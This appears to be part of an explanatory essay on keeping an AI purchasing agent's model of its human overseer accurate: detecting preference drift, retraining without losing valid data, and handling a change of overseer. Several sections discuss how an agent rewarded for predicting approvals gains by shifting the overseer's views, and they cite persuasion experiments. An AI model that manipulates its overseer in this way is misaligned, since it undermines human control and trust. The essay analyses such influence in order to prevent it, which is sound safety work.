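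Telling people about the influence has had mixed results. In the book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the share of people who chose sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that could be due to chance. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning, shown to randomly assigned people before an AI tried to change their views, and reports that it helped.

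In most of these experiments, the researchers had told the AI to persuade people, and none of the participants was supervising it. The experiments therefore show how much such systems can change a willing stranger's views in a few minutes, but not how much an AI purchasing agent would change the views of a professional who works with it for a year.

### Asking the manager which answer she stands by

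A natural remedy is to show the manager her old refusal next to her new approval, and update the model only if she prefers the new answer. This deals well with changes caused by tiredness or misreading. One of Kanwal and Tran's conditions for acceptable influence, *reflective endorsement*, is similar. It requires that the person, looking back from their final preferences, not be too dissatisfied with what happened.

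Bob would pass, because once he is a conspiracy theorist, he endorses having become one. The book experiment comes closest to a real test. After choosing a book, people could keep it or take a dollar instead, and roughly a third kept it. The researchers then revealed which books the chatbot had been promoting and let everyone choose again. In the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, so about one in seven of those who had kept it gave it up.

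The others may have been right to stay, since the sponsored books were chosen at random and were probably no worse than the rest. People stand by a choice both when the persuasion did them no harm and when it worked completely, so endorsement can't settle the question. The manager should still see the two answers side by side, but her endorsement is weak evidence about the agent's own influence.

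### Comparing her with people the agent hasn't influenced

Kanwal and Tran also propose *bounded influence*, which limits how far a system may move someone from where they would otherwise have been. Let $\pi$ be the system's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The influence at time $t$ is the distance $d$ between the person's expected preferences under the two:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big).$$

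The system has to keep this below one limit at every step, and its sum over time below another.

Nobody can observe the manager as she would have been without the agent, but the company can use the method of the book experiment, where random selection meant that any extra demand for sponsored books had to come from the promotion. For a randomly chosen half of the suppliers, the agent attaches only the price and the delivery date, and for the rest it writes its usual notes. After three months, the manager judges orders from both halves without any notes. If she approves 80% in the first half and 92% in the second, the notes have probably changed her judgment. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 140 orders from each half, or more if her answers about the same supplier tend to agree.

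The result still doesn't show whether the change was bad, since the notes may have taught her something. The result also depends on the baseline. Without the agent, she would hear from salespeople, who have interests of their own. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. *DeliberationBench* (2026) measures attitude changes after a conversation with an AI against those in deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss policy proposals. For the manager, a comparable standard would be a briefing from a colleague who gains nothing from either answer.

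### Leaving the agent nothing to gain

Designers can also try to remove the incentive by scoring the agent only against answers the manager gave before it started work. This is the initial-reward objective again, so the answers become outdated, and updating them periodically brings the incentive back. If the agent's training runs across several updates, an agent that changes her views before an update will score better after it. Carroll and colleagues point out that retraining may not undo lock-in either, because an influenced person will restate the influenced preference.

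Separating the two systems seems better. The company trains the overseer model only on answers that the manager gave without seeing the agent's notes or the model's predictions, and never rewards the agent for her approval or for a low disagreement rate. This removes the agent's most direct incentive to influence her, but it may still do so by accident. For example, she may warm to a supplier because she sees its name every day. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a 28-day trial of daily chatbot conversations, reports that talking to the AI shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen it for emotional support. The company therefore still needs the comparison between suppliers.

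### Taking her latest considered word

The simplest rule is to follow whatever the manager said last, provided she had time to think. This respects her authority and needs no theory of influence. Carroll and colleagues open with a case that is hard for this rule. Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her first request was more considered, but what she eats is her decision, and she has changed her mind.

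The word "considered" therefore matters a great deal. The company could count the manager's new answer as considered only if she gave it when rested, without the agent's notes, and on two occasions a few weeks apart. The wait helps because many changes of view reverse. It won't help against an agent that pressures her every day, since she then has no quiet period in which to change back.

### Who judges the overseer?

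Every attempt to sort legitimate changes from illegitimate ones meets the same objection, which is that whoever does the sorting becomes the manager's judge. If an engineer can dismiss the manager's new view as the result of tiredness or manipulation, the engineer is the real overseer. If the agent does the sorting, it could explain away any inconvenient instruction. Kanwal and Tran concede that their framework can't determine which changes are improvements without further value judgments, and Carroll and colleagues note that nudging Diana against her wishes may be paternalistic.

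The best reply is to treat refusals and approvals differently. The agent obeys a present refusal at once, whatever caused it, so nobody has to decide whether it was legitimate. Only a new *standing* approval, which would let the agent act without asking, has to wait. Until it takes effect, the manager can approve each order from the furniture supplier herself, so no one overrules her on any order she sees. The delay limits only what the agent may do in her name without her seeing it. If the supplier gets five orders a day, a wait of 20 working days means 100 extra approvals, which would take her less than two hours.

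This leaves the judge much less to do, but somebody still has to set the length of the wait and decide what counts as a considered answer. The manager can do that herself, in advance. The rule also doesn't catch influence that makes the manager refuse things. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions would gain from a manager who refuses everything unfamiliar, and a competitor's salesman would gain from one who has turned against the furniture supplier. The company may miss some good orders by obeying those refusals, but it can usually place them later, whereas it may not be able to cancel an order the agent should never have placed.

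## How can the model be updated without losing what is still valid?

After the company confirms an alarm and decides that the model should follow the finance manager's new view, someone has to retrain the model. Retraining takes days, and in the meantime the purchasing agent still has to decide on 1,000 orders a day.

### Between the alarm and the repair

In the meantime, the agent should stop acting on its predictions in the affected category and go back to asking the manager. If software subscriptions make up 5% of orders and she has turned against them, the agent will ask her 50 questions a day, best split into two sittings. Her answers also serve as training data, so after four days the company has 200 new examples in the category where they are most useful.

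Sometimes the alarm doesn't show which category has changed. Testing all 20 categories can identify it, but at nine answers per category, that takes 180 answers. While the test is running, the manager can't judge every order herself, so she should spend her time on orders that are expensive or hard to cancel, and any of those she doesn't reach should wait. The agent can carry on with cheap, reversible orders, although about 15% of its decisions on them may be wrong.

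An ordinary program should enforce the suspension, because the agent can't rely on an outdated model's confidence to decide when to ask.

### Few new answers, many old ones

Suppose the company has 9,000 old answers, and 1,000 of them are approvals of a supplier whose orders the manager now always refuses. A 1% audit brings in ten fresh answers a day, about one of them on that supplier. A model that counts all answers equally will keep predicting approval until the refusals outnumber the approvals, which takes about 900 working days. But if the company started again from nothing, it would lose the other 8,000 answers, which are still valid.

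*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem in training language models on people's preferences. Ordinary methods treat a change of mind as noise and give an outdated answer as much weight as a recent one.

### Forgetting by age

A *sliding window* is the simplest remedy. For example, the company trains the model on the latest 1,000 answers and drops the rest. After 500 new answers, the refusals in the window outnumber the approvals, so the model changes its prediction after 50 working days instead of 900. But the window drops old answers whether or not they are still valid. If one order in 1,000 is a lease, a random window of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing no lease.

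A *restart* drops every answer from before the change. It works well if the company applies it only to the affected category, but the company has to define that category correctly. If the manager has turned against only expensive software, deleting all the old software answers also deletes good evidence about cheap software.

*Exponential discounting* reduces the weight of old answers gradually. Son and colleagues use data in which a person, in case $x_i$ at time $t_i$, preferred answer $a_i$ to answer $a_i'$. They look for a scoring rule $r$ that describes the person's preferences at the present time $T$, by minimizing

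$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,a_i',T)\big).$$

$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the person prefers the first answer. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and as it approaches 1 the formula becomes the ordinary one that ignores dates. For the purchasing agent, $x_i$ would be an order, and the two answers would be "approve" and "refuse".

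Son and colleagues add this weighting to *direct preference optimization*, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate scoring model. They replace $r$ with $\tau \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\tau$ is a constant, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of the answer under the model in training and a fixed reference model.

Suppose the company sets $\gamma$ to 0.99 and treats each fresh answer as one time step. The latest answer has a weight of 1, one from 100 answers ago has 0.37, and one from 500 answers ago has 0.007. However long the record is, the weights add up to no more than

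$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100,$$

so the effective sample is about 100 answers instead of 9,000. After 69 fresh answers, the new ones carry half the weight, and the model starts predicting refusals for the supplier after about seven working days.

This speed makes the model's estimates noisier. If the manager approves 90% of orders, a plain average of 9,000 answers is typically off by 0.3 percentage points. With the discount, the estimate is typically off by 2.1 points, the same as a plain average of 199 answers. (This is more than 100 because the weights are uneven.) The noise is much worse in small categories such as software, where the answers have a total weight of only about five. An answer about a lease from 700 answers ago has a weight below 0.001, so it has almost no effect on the estimates.

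The company could instead discount each category separately, so that an old answer about a lease loses weight only when the manager judges another lease. This keeps information about rarely judged categories, but the model would then take 69 lease answers to catch up if the manager's view of leases changed.

Son and colleagues tested their method on data with simulated changes, for example by switching partway from one automatic scoring model to another. They report that it clearly outperformed methods that ignore dates, and did as well as the ordinary method when nothing changed. But they train the model once and deploy it without updating it, so it can still go out of date.

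### Protecting old knowledge

When a company retrains a neural network only on recent answers, the network may become worse at everything else. A common safeguard is to penalize changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a version that Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, the penalty is larger for parameters that mattered more to earlier performance:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,\big(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2.$$

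The first term is the error on the new answers, $\theta_i^{\text{old}}$ is a parameter's previous value, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the simplest case, each parameter is the average answer for one kind of order, and its importance is the number of old answers behind it. The penalty then counts each old answer as $\lambda$ of a new one. With $\lambda = 0.02$, the 1,000 old approvals of the supplier count as 20, and the model changes its prediction after 21 refusals. But the nine old answers about leases count as less than a fifth of one new answer. Using the same $\lambda$ for all parameters therefore creates the same conflict as using a single discount. The penalty also protects a wrong belief based on many answers more than a right one based on few, so the company should lower the penalty where it has found a change.

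Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adjusts this mixture as a language model continues its general training. The method chooses between old and new examples, and uses a larger share of old ones as the model starts to forget. Across several domains and model sizes, it performed as well as or better than fixed mixtures.

That method treats forgetting as damage, which is reasonable for general knowledge but not for an overseer's past approvals. If the purchasing agent's model began to forget the manager's approvals of the dropped supplier, automatic replay could restore them. The company should therefore replay only old answers that she has recently reconfirmed.

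In the invented January and April sessions, the manager gave the same answer on 164 of 200 orders. By the formula used there, about 162 of those answers reflect a view she still holds, and on the other two a slip hides a change in her view. The 164 are therefore about 99% reliable, compared with 90% for all her January answers. Of the 36 answers that changed, only about half reflect a new view, so the company should ask her about those 36 orders a third time before training on them.

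The overseer can't reconfirm all 9,000 old answers, because that would take 150 hours. But if she reconfirms a sample from each category, the company has some reason to keep the other answers in that category.

Some outdated answers are still useful when compared with each other. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) trains AI agents on scores that people give continuously while watching them act. The scorers' standards drift, but probably not much within five seconds, so the method compares only scores from the same five-second window. It also ignores differences smaller than 5% of the full scoring range.

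Suppose the finance manager scores orders from 0 to 100, and after a spending freeze she marks everything 20 points lower. Her old scores are now too high, but if she preferred the desks to the chairs in one sitting last year, she probably still does. If she instead turns against one supplier, comparisons that involve it may reverse.

### Forgetting where the model was wrong

The model's recent mistakes are a better guide to what it should forget than the age of its data. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, present a system that uses them. It chooses one of several AI-written answers for a user and sees a rating only for the one it chose. It therefore has to balance picking the answer it expects the user to like best against trying others to learn more. Ordinary systems of this kind become more certain with every rating and have no way to become less certain. Theirs does:

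1. A small neural network describes each pairing of user and answer by 128 numbers, written $g$, and predicts a rating $\hat r$.
2. A matrix $A^{-1}$ stores how uncertain the system is about each combination of these numbers. Every rating $r$ reduces the uncertainty for pairings similar to the one just rated.
3. If the latest error is larger than that user's running average, and the average isn't already tiny, the system puts some uncertainty back:

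$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g\,g^{\top}.$$

4. A cap stops the system from becoming more uncertain than it was before it saw any data.

The constant $\eta$ is small (0.01 by default), and the added uncertainty affects only pairings that resemble the surprising one. If a user starts to prefer longer answers, the system's uncertainty about the user's preferred length should increase, but its uncertainty about preferred formality should not.

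Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested this on PRISM, whose 1,500 participants had rated answers from 21 language models. They kept 5,011 interactions with clear differences between the answers. After initial training, they inverted every rating from half of the users, so that each of these users' highest-rated answer became the lowest-rated. The table shows the average rating over 20 runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

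| Treatment of the system's certainty | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Restore doubt after surprising errors (PEARL) | 0.641 |
| Reset all certainty when average error is high | 0.621 |
| Never restore doubt | 0.616 |
| Discount by 0.999 per step | 0.614 |
| Ignore uncertainty and always pick the expected best | 0.601 |
| Discount by 0.99 per step | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
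| Choose at random | 0.542 |
| Never update the model | 0.541 |

A perfect chooser would have scored 0.875. When nobody's preferences changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and always picking the option expected to be best scored 0.684, a difference that could be due to chance.

The clearest result is that a model never updated did no better than random choice. The evidence against windows and discounts is weaker than it looks, because the windows covered all users together and even the largest held less than one interaction per user on average. The discounts and windows also applied only to the system's certainty. The learning systems in the main comparison all retrained their rating models on at most the 2,000 latest observations, so the test doesn't show how well discounting works on the training data itself, where Son and colleagues apply it.

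The evidence for selective forgetting also has gaps. The changed users reversed all their preferences, so the test included nobody who changed some views and kept others, the case the method was designed for. PEARL's lead depended on repeated passes through the same interactions. After one pass, it was level with always picking the option with the best expected result, and when only a quarter of the users had changed, it was 1.3 points behind. In a test where preferences changed more gradually, restoring uncertainty added 0.2 points.

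The purchasing agent would need a different version, because it shouldn't place an order just to find out whether the manager objects. It should ask her when the model becomes uncertain. After a wrong prediction about one software subscription, it would then ask about the next few. But a single mistake by the manager can also trigger the update, so the company should use the update to decide which questions the agent asks, and wait for more answers before changing any predictions.

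### Models kept as written notes

An overseer model can also be a set of notes that a language model reads before each decision. A company can correct a note without retraining anything. If the manager says "no more orders from that supplier", one sentence can replace hundreds of examples. But a person or program still has to decide which notes to keep.

*DynamicMem* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI memory systems update what they know about a user without losing what is still valid. The researchers generated 15 months of activity for ten invented users across 16 apps, such as email, shopping and fitness. The users' circumstances, habits and preferences changed over time, and the systems had to infer most of these from the users' activity. At five quarterly checkpoints, the researchers asked what was true of each user at that time. They scored facts that had stayed true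 since the first checkpoint separately from facts that had just changed.

Of the five systems, A-Mem, which revises and links its notes, was the best at remembering stable habits by the end. But on preferences that had just changed, its score fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the fifth. HippoRAG2, which stores new statements next to old ones without merging them, did best on changed preferences, averaging 68% against 56% to 59% for the other four.

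Xie and colleagues attribute much of this to merging. SimpleMem, for example, combines related memories into summaries. At the first three checkpoints, it correctly reported, based on a single email, that one user liked to learn from technical white papers and webinars. As records of workshops and cooking accumulated, that email dropped out of the search results. By the last checkpoint, SimpleMem reported only that the user liked hands-on learning, although the preference hadn't changed. A finance manager's one remark about leases could be lost in the same way among thousands of routine orders.

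A stronger language model may not help much, because in more than 93% of the failures examined, the evidence from the memory system was missing, irrelevant or ambiguous. However, another AI model classified the failures, and the users were synthetic. The 383 recorded changes also average only about 32 per type of fact at each checkpoint, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

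Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, object to overwriting for another reason. It erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has only withdrawn. Suppose the old note says that the manager approves orders from a certain supplier:

| What she says now | What has changed | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't want to buy from them any more" | Her view | Predict refusal |
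| "Don't approve their orders for me any more" | Only her permission | Ask her about each order |

If the company replaces the note with "refuse" in both cases, the agent will block orders she would have approved herself. If it deletes the note, the agent may read her old approvals in the log and conclude that it can approve the orders.

Lu and colleagues' system therefore writes each note with four parts: the claim, the evidence for it, the situations where it applies, and its status (active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted). On 5,000 questions about simulated users, an AI model that read these notes chose the right answer 53.7% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the best competing memory system. Giving the model the full history raised accuracy to 56.9% but used about 60 times as much text.

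The extra fields account for only a small part of this lead. Plain notes without evidence, scope or status scored 1.3 points lower with one AI model and 1.9 with another. Withdrawn preferences are a more serious problem. In a smaller test of ten invented conversations where the user had withdrawn a preference, the notes recorded every withdrawal, but of the two AI models that read them, one answered correctly only once and the other only twice. When a new preference had replaced the old one, both got nine out of ten right.

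Recording that a permission was withdrawn doesn't make a language model comply, so the purchasing agent's company should have an ordinary program read the status field and block any automatic approval that relies on a withdrawn permission.

### What else a change puts in doubt

One cause often changes several things about a user at once. In one of Xie and colleagues' invented histories, a user with back pain makes a New Year's effort to get fitter. The user buys home gym equipment, starts strength training three times a week, and comes to prefer structured workouts based on data. A memory system that updated only its record of the equipment would be wrong about the user's training routine and workout preferences.

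The manager's reason for a change helps show which other predictions are in doubt. If she dropped a supplier because of its working conditions, her approvals of other firms that use the same factories are doubtful too. If the problem was late deliveries, those approvals are probably fine, but orders that use the same courier may not be. A program can search for other approvals with the same reason if the company records her reasons with her answers.

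The company should mark the related approvals as doubtful and check them, because a shared reason doesn't prove that the manager's other views have changed. Suppose she judges nine orders in each of five related categories, and the company treats a category as changed if the model gets at least three wrong. If she makes no mistakes, the chance of a false alarm in at least one of the five is about 4%, and the check detects 97% of categories where the model's error rate has risen to 60%. The check takes her 45 minutes.

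The system shouldn't generalize a new approval in the same way. If she starts approving one supplier again, that doesn't permit it to buy automatically from similar firms.

### Testing an update before it goes live

Xie and colleagues' split between stable and changed facts is a good basis for testing any update, because a single overall score can hide new errors about facts that haven't changed. In the earlier software example, the model was wrong about 7.75% of all orders. Suppose an update cuts its error on software from 60% to 5% but raises its error on everything else from 5% to 8%. The overall error is then 7.85%, slightly higher than before the update.

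To test what changed, the company should keep some of the manager's recent answers out of training. Of the 200 software answers she gave during the suspension, it might train on 124 and hold back 76. The new version passes if it gets no more than six of the 76 wrong. As calculated earlier, a version with a 15% error rate would pass a single check only about 5% of the time. Each new attempt gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck, so the company needs fresh answers for each one.

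To check that the update preserved what is still valid, the company can test the model on 76 old answers that she has reconfirmed, again keeping them out of training. This is enough to catch serious damage, but reliably detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% would take about 550 answers. Reconfirmed answers also tend to come from easy orders, because she is more likely to contradict herself on close ones.

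Comparing the two versions can reveal smaller damage without using any of the manager's time. An update can't raise the error rate by more than the share of predictions it changes. The company can run both versions on last month's 19,000 orders for things other than software. If they disagree on 95 orders, or 0.5%, the update can't have raised the error rate across all 19,000 by more than half a percentage point. If they disagree on many more, the manager can judge a sample of the disagreements to find out which version is right more often.

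The company also needs to be able to restore the earlier version, because many changes of view are later reversed. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *EvoArena* that AI agents often fail when their memory holds only the latest state, because an overwritten rule may still apply elsewhere or become valid again. Their remedy is a permanent log in which each entry records a note before and after the change, the reason for the change, and the evidence. The log raised average accuracy by only 1.5%, but it also lets people trace and undo a bad update.

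Restoring an earlier version of the model is risky because it may include approvals that the manager has since withdrawn. The company should keep her withdrawals in a separate list that applies whichever version is running.

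## What happens when the overseer is replaced or changes role?

Suppose a new finance manager replaces the old one. The purchasing agent still has a model that predicts the old manager's answers correctly 95% of the time, but the new manager has never given it permission to buy anything. Two things could carry over from the old manager, each with or without the other. One is *information*, meaning evidence about which orders a finance manager here would approve. The other is *authority*, meaning permissions that let the agent act without asking the new manager.

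| What the old manager leaves behind | Does it help predict the successor? | Does it still permit orders? |
|---|---|---|
| A board rule that lets the finance office restock supplies up to $500 without review | Yes, she works under the same rule | Yes, the board gave the permission |
| A signed two-year cleaning contract | Hardly, she may dislike it | Yes, for what the contract covers |
| A habit of giving late suppliers a second chance | Perhaps | No |
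| A willingness to pay unknown suppliers in advance | Probably not | No |

A permission remains valid after the manager leaves if it came from a lasting source, such as the board, a written policy or a contract, but not if it rested only on her own tolerance for risk. The company let her take certain risks because it trusted her judgment and could hold her responsible for the results, and neither reason applies once she has gone. Her old approvals may still be useful evidence of what her successor would approve, but the agent needs someone's permission to act on it.

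### When legal authority ends

The law has dealt with a similar problem for centuries. A legal *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*, who is bound by what the agent does. A computer program can't be an agent in this sense (Kleinberger, 2011), so these rules apply to the purchasing agent only by analogy.

The *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* come from a summary of case law that American courts often follow. Under its rules, an individual principal's death ends the agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Authority ends earlier if circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. But an agent that knows of the death can't extend its authority by predicting what the principal would have wanted, however sure it is.

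Older law gave less protection to people who didn't know a principal had died. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, a New York case from 1889, the court held that an agent's act after his principal's death was void, although the person dealing with the agent had no notice of the death. Modern statutes tend to protect such people. The Arizona Legislature's *Revocation; termination; effect; notice* binds the principal's successors to what an agent does in good faith under a durable power of attorney without actual knowledge of the death. Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023) ends an agency for everyone who has notice of the principal's death or incapacity. It exempts agents that have their own stake in the property, but a purchasing program has no such stake.

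Actions that an agent completed before its overseer changed remain valid. In *In re Capuzzi Estate*, a 2004 Michigan case, the court reasoned that an action completed before the principal's death needs no further authority, so the death doesn't revoke it. An order that the agent placed on the manager's last day therefore stands even if the goods arrive a month later. If the agent repeats an order every month, each order is a new act that needs authority.

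These rules mostly concern a principal who dies, but here the principal is the company, which continues, and the manager is more like one of its agents. Under Utah Code's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), an agent's authority ends when the agent resigns, and the whole power of attorney ends too unless it provides for another agent. This supports tying permissions to the office if the company intends them to outlast the manager's tenure, and to the named manager otherwise.

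### How much of the old model fits?

The company knows the date of a handover, so it doesn't need a CUSUM to find it. It needs to know how far the successor's judgments differ from the old manager's, and it can start from three places:

- **The predecessor's model** is detailed and reflects this company's suppliers and budgets, but it includes her personal habits.
- **A population model**, trained on many managers, leaves out one person's quirks but knows less about this company.
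- **A mixture** starts between the two and moves as the successor answers.

For a mixture, let $\lambda$ be the probability that the successor judges a category of orders as her predecessor did, and $1-\lambda$ the probability that she judges it like a typical manager. After each answer,

$$\frac{\lambda_{\text{new}}}{1-\lambda_{\text{new}}} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{predecessor's model})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{population model})}.$$

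Suppose the predecessor's model gives an order a 90% chance of approval and the population model gives it 30%. The odds that the successor resembles her predecessor are divided by seven if she refuses and triple if she approves. Her answer doesn't help distinguish the models when both give the same probability, so the early questions should focus on orders where the models differ. The company should keep a separate $\lambda$ for each category, because she may share her predecessor's views on furniture but not on software.

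The number of old answers shouldn't decide how much they count. Suppose the predecessor approved a share $p_0$ of orders in a category, and the company treats this as worth $k$ answers from the successor. If she then approves $s$ of $n$ orders, her estimated approval rate is

$$\frac{k\,p_0+s}{k+n}, \qquad k=\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{v}-1,$$

where $v$ is the variance of a successor's approval rate around her predecessor's. The predecessor approved 90% of 1,000 orders, and the successor has refused her first five. If all 1,000 old answers count, the estimate is still 89.6%. If successors typically differ from their predecessors by about nine percentage points, $k$ is about 10 and the estimate falls to 60%. If they typically differ by 17 points, $k$ is about 2 and the estimate is 26%.

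One manager's record can't show how much managers differ. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can be from its error on the whole population. With $m$ people giving $n$ answers each, the bound depends mainly on

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\text{variation within a person}}{n}+\text{variation between people}\right).$$

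More answers per person shrink only the first term in the brackets. Suppose a model's error averages 10% and varies between managers by eight points. An estimate from 100 answers by one manager is typically off by 8.5 points, while one answer each from 100 managers reduces that to 3 points. A company that has had only two finance managers has to take its population model from elsewhere, perhaps from the heads of other departments, or guess a large value for $v$.

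### Fitting a model to a new person

Several research groups have worked on fitting a model to someone new from a handful of answers. Most of them build on the same idea, which different papers call reward factorization, low-rank reward modeling or reward features. They give person $h$ a score for response $y$ to case $x$ that is a weighted sum of shared features:

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_{j} w_{h,j}\,\phi_j(x,y).$$

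The system learns the features $\phi_j$ from many people's answers and then keeps them fixed. For a new person, it learns only the weights $w_{h,j}$. As before, the logistic function turns the difference between two scores into the probability that she prefers the first response. In the Reddit and chatbot studies below, people choose between two texts, but "approve" and "refuse" can also serve as the two responses.

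An invented example shows why this requires fewer answers from the new overseer. Suppose a manager's score for approving a contract is $2\times\text{reliability}-a\times\text{years}+\text{savings}$, and refusing scores zero. For a three-year contract with a reliable supplier (1) and good savings (1), a predecessor with $a=0.5$ gives a score of 1.5, or an 82% chance of approval. A successor who dislikes long commitments, with $a=1.5$, gives −1.5, or 18%. Once the model has estimated her $a$ from a few answers, it can correct its predictions about leases, subscriptions and service contracts together. But if no feature measures the length of a commitment, more answers from her won't help much.

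Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from this approach in *LoRe*. On PRISM, their method predicted the choices of 643 new people with 71.0% accuracy after about four answers each, compared with 61.0% for one model shared by everybody. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) reran the comparison and didn't reproduce the gain. Its own method also learns starting weights that need only one small adjustment for each new person, and its training puts more emphasis on people who are hard to predict. The table shows accuracy on new people.

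| Test | Answers per new person | Method | Fitted to the person | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, real people | About 4 | LoRe, tested by Bose and colleagues | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| PRISM, real people | A few | LoRe, rerun in *One Adapts to Any* | 63.1% | 64.2% |
| PRISM, real people | A few | Learned starting weights | 64.9% | 64.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 real people | 50 | LoRe, tested by Bose and colleagues | 66.2% | 60.0% |
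| Reddit summaries, 20 real people | 50 | LoRe, rerun in *One Adapts to Any* | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| Reddit summaries, 20 real people | 50 | Learned starting weights | 69.0% | 67.8% |
| PersonalLLM, 1,000 simulated people | 9 | LoRe, tested by Bose and colleagues | 93.3% | 86.4% |

The rerun had a stronger shared model, which explains part of the difference but not why LoRe itself scored eight points lower on PRISM. Researchers promoting a rival method have little reason to get the best out of LoRe, so its true performance may lie between the two results. Even so, the safest reading is that a few answers from a real person improve predictions by between zero and a few points. Accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth of PRISM users was 37.9%, although some of their low scores were probably due to chance, since each person had few test questions.

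Two studies measured whether people liked the results. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, had 28 volunteers make 15 choices each, then tested replies adapted to them. The volunteers preferred the adapted reply to GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), trained a language model on over a million simulated preferences to adapt its replies to a person's earlier choices, with no separate weights to fit. Simulated reviewers preferred its replies to an ordinary model's 78.4% of the time after four choices and 80.4% after eight. In a trial with 50 real people and 11 questions, its replies were preferred 68.2% of the time. Neither trial with real people compared the replies with ones adapted to somebody else, so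 part of the gain could come from changes that most people like. That comparison matters most for a handover, because the company already has a model fitted to somebody else.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated people who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length. After ten answers from a new person, their method predicted that person's choices about 70% of the time. When they learned the features without recording who had given which answer, fitting the feature weights to a new person did not help. A company that wants to prepare for handovers therefore has to record, from the start, which manager gave each answer.

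The choice of questions also matters. Shenfeld and colleagues picked each question to reduce their uncertainty about the person's weights as much as possible, and in simulations 15 such questions did as well as more than 40 random ones. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes identifying features that a robot's earlier teaching data leaves unclear, then using them to correct the robot's starting assumptions and pointing them out to a person. If every lease the old manager saw was for one year, the company can't tell from her record how she felt about five-year leases, so it should ask the successor about those early. Background information can also help, but *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that reward models don't use personal profiles reliably.

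None of the accuracies for real people is close to 95%. A person's choice between two plausible texts is probably harder to predict than a manager's decision about printer paper, so the figures don't apply directly. But they suggest using the successor's first few answers to choose better questions, not to justify letting the agent act alone.

### When the disagreements are rare and expensive

A successor can agree with her predecessor on almost every order and still need a very different model. Suppose the company handles about 1,000 orders a day, one of which is a lease, and the old model is wrong about the successor on 60% of leases but only 5% of everything else. Its overall error rate is 5.06%. If a wrong ordinary decision costs $20 and a wrong lease costs $50,000, the ordinary errors cost about $1,000 a day on average and the lease errors $30,000. A mixture with a single $\lambda$ for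 all orders would settle on the predecessor's model because it fits well on average. A random sample of 76 orders would have only a 7% chance of including a lease.

Reviewing rare decisions takes little of the successor's time. She can judge every lease herself in about a minute a day, or an hour a day if each one deserves that. She can also judge 30 past or invented leases in her first week, which would show the agent what she cares about without waiting six weeks for 30 real ones. The agent should ask most of its early questions about categories with, say, 50 expensive orders a day, because those orders are too numerous for her to keep reviewing properly and too costly to get wrong.

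### The purchasing agent's handover

Suppose that of the 1,000 daily orders, 600 fall under board rules or signed contracts, in four categories. Another 300 are cheap and easy to cancel, in five categories. The last 100 are about ten a day in each of ten further categories, plus the daily lease. The handover could go like this:

1. **Before the old manager leaves,** the company sorts every standing permission by who gave it. Those from the board, a policy or a contract continue. Her personal ones lapse at the end of her last day, and an ordinary program enforces this.
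2. **Before the successor starts,** she judges nine past orders from each of the 20 categories, 180 in all, over a few days. She doesn't see the old manager's answers or the model's predictions. If she disagrees with the old model on four or more of the nine, the company stops using it for that category and starts again from the mixture.
3. **On her first day,** she receives the list of lapsed permissions and renews the ones she wants, with limits and an end date. The rest stay lapsed if she does nothing.
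4. **For the first four weeks,** she can permit the agent to follow the old model on the 300 cheap orders, except in categories that failed the first check. The old model provides the information here, and the successor provides the authority. She decides the other 100 herself and checks a random 20 of the cheap ones, which takes two hours a day in three sittings.
5. **The company releases categories one by one.** A category passes when the model has made at most six errors on 76 randomly chosen orders that it hasn't trained on, the test that assumes a model is bad until the answers show otherwise. Where she decides ten orders a day, this takes about eight working days, provided that she answers before seeing the prediction. The five cheap categories share 20 checks a day and take 19 days in total.
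6. **The lease category stays with her.** At one a day, 76 answers would take almost four months, and asking is cheap.

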